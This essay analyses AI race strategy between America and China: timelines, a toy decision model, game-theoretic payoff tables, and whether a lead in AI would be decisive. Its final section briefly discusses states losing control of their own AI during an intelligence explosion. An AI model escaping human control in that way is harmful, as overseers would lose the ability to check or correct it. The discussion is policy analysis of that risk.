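The progress of AI in 2026 is better evidence, and it shifted the views of some people who had doubted short timelines. One of them, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

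AI's progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics. He also cites the research group METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to its use of AI.

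Patel argues that models improve fastest where they can check their answers, as they can with a mathematical proof. He thinks much of AI research can be checked in the same way, because a new training method either makes a model better at predicting text it hasn't seen or it doesn't. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that mathematics is more than proof, and that AI has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI companies care more about what works than about theory.

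Another critic, Cindy Wu, pointed out that someone has to define a good measure of progress first, and that this is most of the difficulty. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) suggests several measures, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He also admits that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. These admissions are some evidence that he isn't a zealot.

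But Patel writes that he had also been debating the question with people on and off his podcast. Thomas Larsen, one of three people who worked with him on much of the essay, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Patel also draws on conversations with a friend who is an AI researcher. His case shows that new results can persuade a doubter, but not that they would have persuaded him if he had been talking to different people.

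### Learning or conforming

Learning and conforming can look the same from outside, since in both cases people come to agree with those around them, but agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it independently. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. Then a well-informed friend comes to believe in it, which the person thinks is twice as likely to happen if the belief is true as if it is false. The odds double to 2 to 9, or 18%. If five such friends each worked it out independently, the odds would double five times, to 32 to 9, or 78%. If four of them copied the fifth, the answer would still be 18%. The numbers are invented, but anyone who watches friends come to believe one by one has the same problem of telling independent judgments from copied ones.

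The timing of a change of mind can help show whether someone is learning or conforming. Learning should lead to a shift after a surprising result, while conforming should lead to one after a new job, a move to San Francisco or a Politburo meeting. Patel's views shifted after a remarkable run of results, which suggests learning. Sun's shifted after her friends' conversions and her own daily use of AI, so her case fits both explanations.

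It also matters whether people change their minds in both directions. Someone who treats every breakthrough as a sign that AGI is near and every failure as unimportant isn't learning from either. Someone who doubted AI because it couldn't do mathematics, and decided once it could that mathematics had never been a good test, isn't learning from the evidence either.

Disagreement inside a group is also reassuring. In Patel's (2026) episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They know the same evidence and many of the same people, yet they hadn't simply adopted one number. They agreed that even the lower figure called for a serious plan, and that America should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty.

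Forecasts with dates are the hardest to adjust to match one's friends' opinions. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Within about a year, outsiders can compare those forecasts with events and see whether either man revises his views. Chinese officials publish almost no dated forecasts, so outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether they, too, are learning from events.

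## Whether ideology and pragmatism are the right categories

Most of the American conduct that analysts call ideological would be practical if AGI were close. Dean Ball, who worked on America's AI Action Plan, writes in Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* that the American economy is increasingly a "highly leveraged bet on deep learning". The bet rests on the assumptions that advanced AI is possible soon, that it will matter enormously, and that computing power is the most important factor in achieving it. Anyone who accepts all three has a sound business reason to build data centres.

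Ball calls China's strategy "sensible" too and, like Qian, notices that each country's approach suits its strengths. He also describes how deployment can be the impractical choice, because a company can spend a lot of effort on tools that make today's model work in a factory and then find that the next model works without them.

### Doctrine in Chinese policy

China's deployment policy also has a doctrine behind it. In Marxist theory, history advances as a society develops its productive forces, the labour, tools and knowledge it uses to make things. The State Council's promise that AI will bring a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces is both a forecast and an application of the Party's official theory. Even very low adoption of AI would be unlikely to make the Party give up that theory.

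Self-reliance, another part of the doctrine, is practical for a country whose suppliers may cut it off. But Graylin writes that Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips slow down Chinese laboratories, and that Beijing has pushed some of them to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. Beijing may have calculated that independence is worth the delay, or it may value independence for its own sake.

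Party control is the clearest case of a goal that can be called either ideological or pragmatic. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) points out that Chinese regulations require frontier AI systems to "uphold core socialist values". Drexel is a severe critic of Beijing who wants America to promote its own values through AI, but the rule is public. The rule does not help hospitals read scans, but the Party might still consider it very practical, because a chatbot that criticises the Party could weaken its hold on power. Almost any policy is pragmatic if one accepts its purpose, so calling China pragmatic leaves out what its government is trying to achieve.

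### What the two words do capture

Matt Sheehan told Thompson that China "evaluates new pieces of evidence without the conclusion in mind". If he is right, "ideological" and "pragmatic" describe a real difference. Suppose two governments adopt the same plan and the results disappoint both. If one changes its aims and the other explains the results away, it seems fair to call the first pragmatic and the second ideological, whatever the plan was.

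This test doesn't neatly separate America from China. After Mythos, the Trump administration adopted the safety testing it had once scorned, and Beijing considered new limits on its best models. Both governments changed their methods when they learned something new, but neither clearly changed its aims.

American companies haven't really faced the test, because deep learning has kept working. Ball expects the country to stay "all in" until there is "a major shift in vibes", which suggests that mood may matter as much as results. China's test may come in 2027, when its adoption rate for AI agents and similar applications is supposed to pass 70%. If it falls short, Beijing's response will be better evidence of whether its strategy is pragmatic than the target was.

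The words "ideology" and "pragmatism" are therefore useful for describing how a government behaves over several years, but much less useful for explaining why it first chose to focus on frontier AI or on deployment.

### Four questions

Four separate factors explain a state's choice of AI strategy better than ideology or pragmatism does: how likely AGI is within the period the state is planning for, whether being first would bring a lasting advantage, what resources the state has, and what it values.

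The same forecast can be urgent or irrelevant depending on how far ahead a planner looks. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if scaling laws hold, as many leaders of frontier laboratories expect. That is about the length of one Chinese five-year plan, but a politician facing an election next year might reasonably focus on more immediate issues.

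Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the government, propose a similar breakdown in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The essay first appeared in Foreign Affairs and is also available from Kritik Bakis. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a while, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. The answers combine into eight possible worlds, and the essay offers Washington different advice for each.

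| Superintelligence within reach? | Catching up | China racing? | Main advice for Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Hard | Yes | Consider a new Manhattan Project and the tightest enforceable export controls |
| Yes | Hard | No | Protect the lead and use it carefully, without mobilising as if for war |
| Yes | Easy | Yes | Race defensively and prepare the country for AI-enabled attacks |
| Yes | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences, or consider holding back |
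| No | Hard | Yes | Pay for steady research and push adoption at home and abroad |
| No | Hard | No | Use a comfortable lead for safety and broad prosperity |
| No | Easy | Yes | Compete to spread American systems, perhaps by opening them |
| No | Easy | No | Compete on deployment, much as countries did over 5G |

The advice for the first four worlds, where superintelligence is possible, ranges from a Manhattan Project to possibly holding back. So a government that was sure superintelligence was coming would still have to decide how to respond. Sullivan's own 2022 chip policy makes most sense if rivals find it hard to catch up, which the essay treats as an open question.

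Sullivan and Feldman want officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and prepare for the worst of the others. Intelligence agencies would track the pace of progress, the speed of copying and Chinese investment, and update the odds of each world. A government that did this would be pragmatic in the sense that the objections above do not rule out, even if it decided to race because of those odds.

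Their third question covers what a rival is doing but not why. The questions about resources and values are meant to help explain the reasons.

### A toy model

A toy model shows how the four questions fit together. The numbers are invented, and the model treats a state as one planner with one pot of money. The state favours the frontier when

p × q × V > D.

Here p is the chance of AGI within the planning period, and q is the chance that extra effort would then secure a lasting lead. V is the value of that lead, and D is what the state would gain by spending the same money on deployment.

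Two states might both have p = 0.5, V = 100 and D = 10. The first thinks a lead would probably be hard to copy, and sets q at 0.4. Racing is worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20 to it, which is more than 10, so it races. The second expects to catch up quickly, as many of the Chinese researchers and officials Chan describes do, and sets q at 0.1. Racing is worth only 5 to it, so it deploys.

The two states hold the same belief about AGI, so an analyst who called the first AGI-pilled and the second sceptical would be wrong about the second. Even if the second state became certain of AGI, racing would be worth 10 to it, no more than deployment. With these numbers, evidence that Chinese officials had come to expect AGI would not show that they were about to race for it.

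Resources affect both q and D. A shortage of chips lowers q, because extra money buys less of a lead, while a large manufacturing sector raises D. If D were 25 for the first state, it would deploy too. Values affect V. If the second state wanted world leadership badly enough to set V at 300, racing would be worth 15 and it would race. Someone who sees only that a state is deploying can't tell whether it doubts AGI, expects to catch up, has better uses for the money, or has little wish to dominate.

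The model leaves out fear. Suppose the second state also expected a loss of 100 from a rival's lasting lead, and thought its own effort had a 20% chance of preventing that lead if AGI arrived. This would raise the value of racing by 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10, to 15, and the state would race even without any ambition to dominate.

The model also leaves out how rivals react. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* warns that a bet that looks profitable in isolation can turn out badly once others respond. It therefore calls for a separate defence of the claim that racing remains America's best bet after rivals react.

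### Racing as a game

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum add the reactions back. They begin with payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept, then revise them twice. Each number is the payoff to one country, and only the order of the numbers is supposed to matter.

| | It races alone | Both hold back | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
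| A supporter's view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After also doubting that a lead would be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the dominant strategy because it is the better choice whatever the rival does. In the last row, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer dominant.

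This is true in the strict sense, but racing is never worse in that row, and it is better if the rival races. With these payoffs, a government unsure whether its rival will race would have reason to race. The case for restraint therefore depends on their further claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. They take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race, and point out that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory.

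Graylin prefers a different game, the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. In his version, the stag is superintelligence and the hares are practical uses of AI. America is chasing the stag by itself while China collects hares. He recommends that both countries hunt hares for now and go after the stag together later, once they know how to manage the dangers.

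In a stag hunt, a lone hunter never catches the stag. The people who want America to race think it can build superintelligence alone and would benefit enormously from doing so. The stag hunt can't be used to persuade them because it is based on the assumption that they are wrong.

### The case for a lasting lead

Most of this disagreement is about q. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sets out the argument for a high q in three steps. First, recursive self-improvement turns a small lead in AI into a large one. Even a chip shortage might not stop this, because AI could design better chips. Second, the leader turns its AI into military power. Third, it uses that power, or the threat of it, to shut down rival AI programmes, after which nobody can catch up.

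Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the most vivid version in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He imagines superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that turn out thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He argues that a lead of months could be decisive if AI advances from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time. He hopes America wouldn't have to attack anyone. Once it was clearly going to win, it could promise not to interfere in China's affairs and offer a share of the benefits, in return for rules to stop superintelligence from spreading.

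Small disagreements about each step compound. With the other numbers in the toy model unchanged, someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones succeed, gets q = 0.34 and races. Someone who gives each step 50% gets about 0.13 and deploys. Although the first person sounds like a zealot and the second like a sceptic, they differ by only 20 percentage points on any one step.

### Would the lead grow?

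Recent history mostly supports those who doubt that America can keep a durable lead in AI. Graylin writes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12 to 14 months to two or three, even as the United States tightened its export controls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* similarly argues that America's greater resources had not produced a durable gap in capability, though it had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

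Graylin's figure of two or three months probably understates the whole gap. Liang Wenfeng put his own company, DeepSeek, 12 to 18 months behind, even though he has an incentive to overstate its progress. Benchmarks may also miss some of what the American laboratories can do, including with models they haven't released. Graylin points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos at hacking, but that shows only that one American company caught up with another.

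Believers in a lasting lead have also made at least one prediction that looks doubtful. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a pitch in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. But Kimi K3 came close to the frontier in the summer of 2026.

Their best reply is that all this happened before AI could do most AI research. If research became ten times faster and China stayed three months behind, those three months would contain what used to be two and a half years of progress, so the gap in capability would be ten times larger. Even Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the present race a fiction, finds it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

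Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen but see two obstacles. First, the leader may need to be a long way ahead. On an imaginary scale of capability, AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Second, rivals can steal the leader's model. On an influential five-level scale of AI security, only the top level protects a company against a determined operation by a major state, and most observers put AI companies at level two or three. A thief would still need the chips and skill to run the stolen model and improve it. AI might also help laboratories protect themselves, but it would help thieves too.

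Opinion on the first step has shifted in both directions. Drexel wrote in June 2026 that even many bullish researchers were increasingly sceptical of a sudden takeoff, but by November Dwarkesh Patel had become less sceptical. If AI does automate its own research in the next few years, the past few years will be a poor guide to how long a lead lasts.

### Would it bring dominance?

Sheehan and nuclear security specialists have doubts about the second step. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* summarises one reason for them from the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that a state whose missiles and submarines were becoming easier to find could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

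China's military researchers are more worried. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could cut the time for American nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. China has about 620 warheads, and its deterrent works only if enough of them would survive a first strike.

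These studies are evidence that the second step isn't only a Californian idea. But imagining threats is part of a military researcher's job, and these researchers fear AI that finds missiles, which is much narrower than superintelligence. China has been protecting its deterrent in ordinary ways that don't require AGI, with about 320 new silos in its northern deserts and a missile test from a submarine in July.

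The fear matters even if it is mistaken. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls the capabilities speculative but says foreign governments might still be extremely concerned about them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a state afraid of a first strike may be quicker to fire in a crisis.

Graylin argues that armed forces can't adopt a new model quickly enough for a short lead to matter. Approving one for classified American military work can take over 12 months, and planners reportedly used a 20-month-old version of Claude for recent operations against Iran. This is a good objection to the claim that a lead of a few months matters in peacetime. But a government that believed the century was at stake would presumably approve models faster. Graylin also says that Chinese agencies have far fewer delays, which gives little reassurance to Americans who fear that China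 will get there first.

Writers on the AI race often cite nuclear weapons as a precedent. Graylin and Drexel both stress that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the writer Dan Wang, who expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind an American superintelligence, as the Soviet Union did with the bomb. Roggeveen replies that being first mattered in the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Nazi Germany had built the bomb. It is less clear that coming second mattered much in the Cold War.

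America also chose not to use its monopoly to stop the Soviet programme by force, so the precedent is weak evidence about a state that would. Graylin concedes something similar. He thinks an American lead could disappear within weeks or months unless America were willing to use untested AI in an all-out surprise attack on China, and he expects China's response to be devastating. A state that would never launch such an attack should therefore set q lower than one that would, even if they agree about the technology. So the second of the four questions depends partly on the fourth.

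### Stopping the leader, or losing control

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think states that saw themselves falling behind would have strong incentives to sabotage the leader's data centres or even bomb them, which would make a decisive lead harder to reach. But in their later paper with Matthew Rendall, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they find it hard to imagine America or China going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, though they think either might take the risk if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. Cyberattacks are more likely, but nobody knows whether they would do enough damage.

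Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a state has a decisive advantage only if it controls its own AI. An intelligence explosion could make a lead decisive, but it would also make it easier to lose control, because there would be less time to check each new system before it helped build the next. Supporters of racing can reply that AI will help with safety research too. They can add that an American laboratory with a comfortable lead could slow down, but a laboratory with a rival three months behind it might not feel able to.

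The toy model shows roughly how much this matters. If the first state, with q = 0.4, thought it had only an even chance of keeping control, its q would fall to 0.2. Racing would then be worth 10, the same as deployment, before counting the harm an uncontrolled superintelligence might do.
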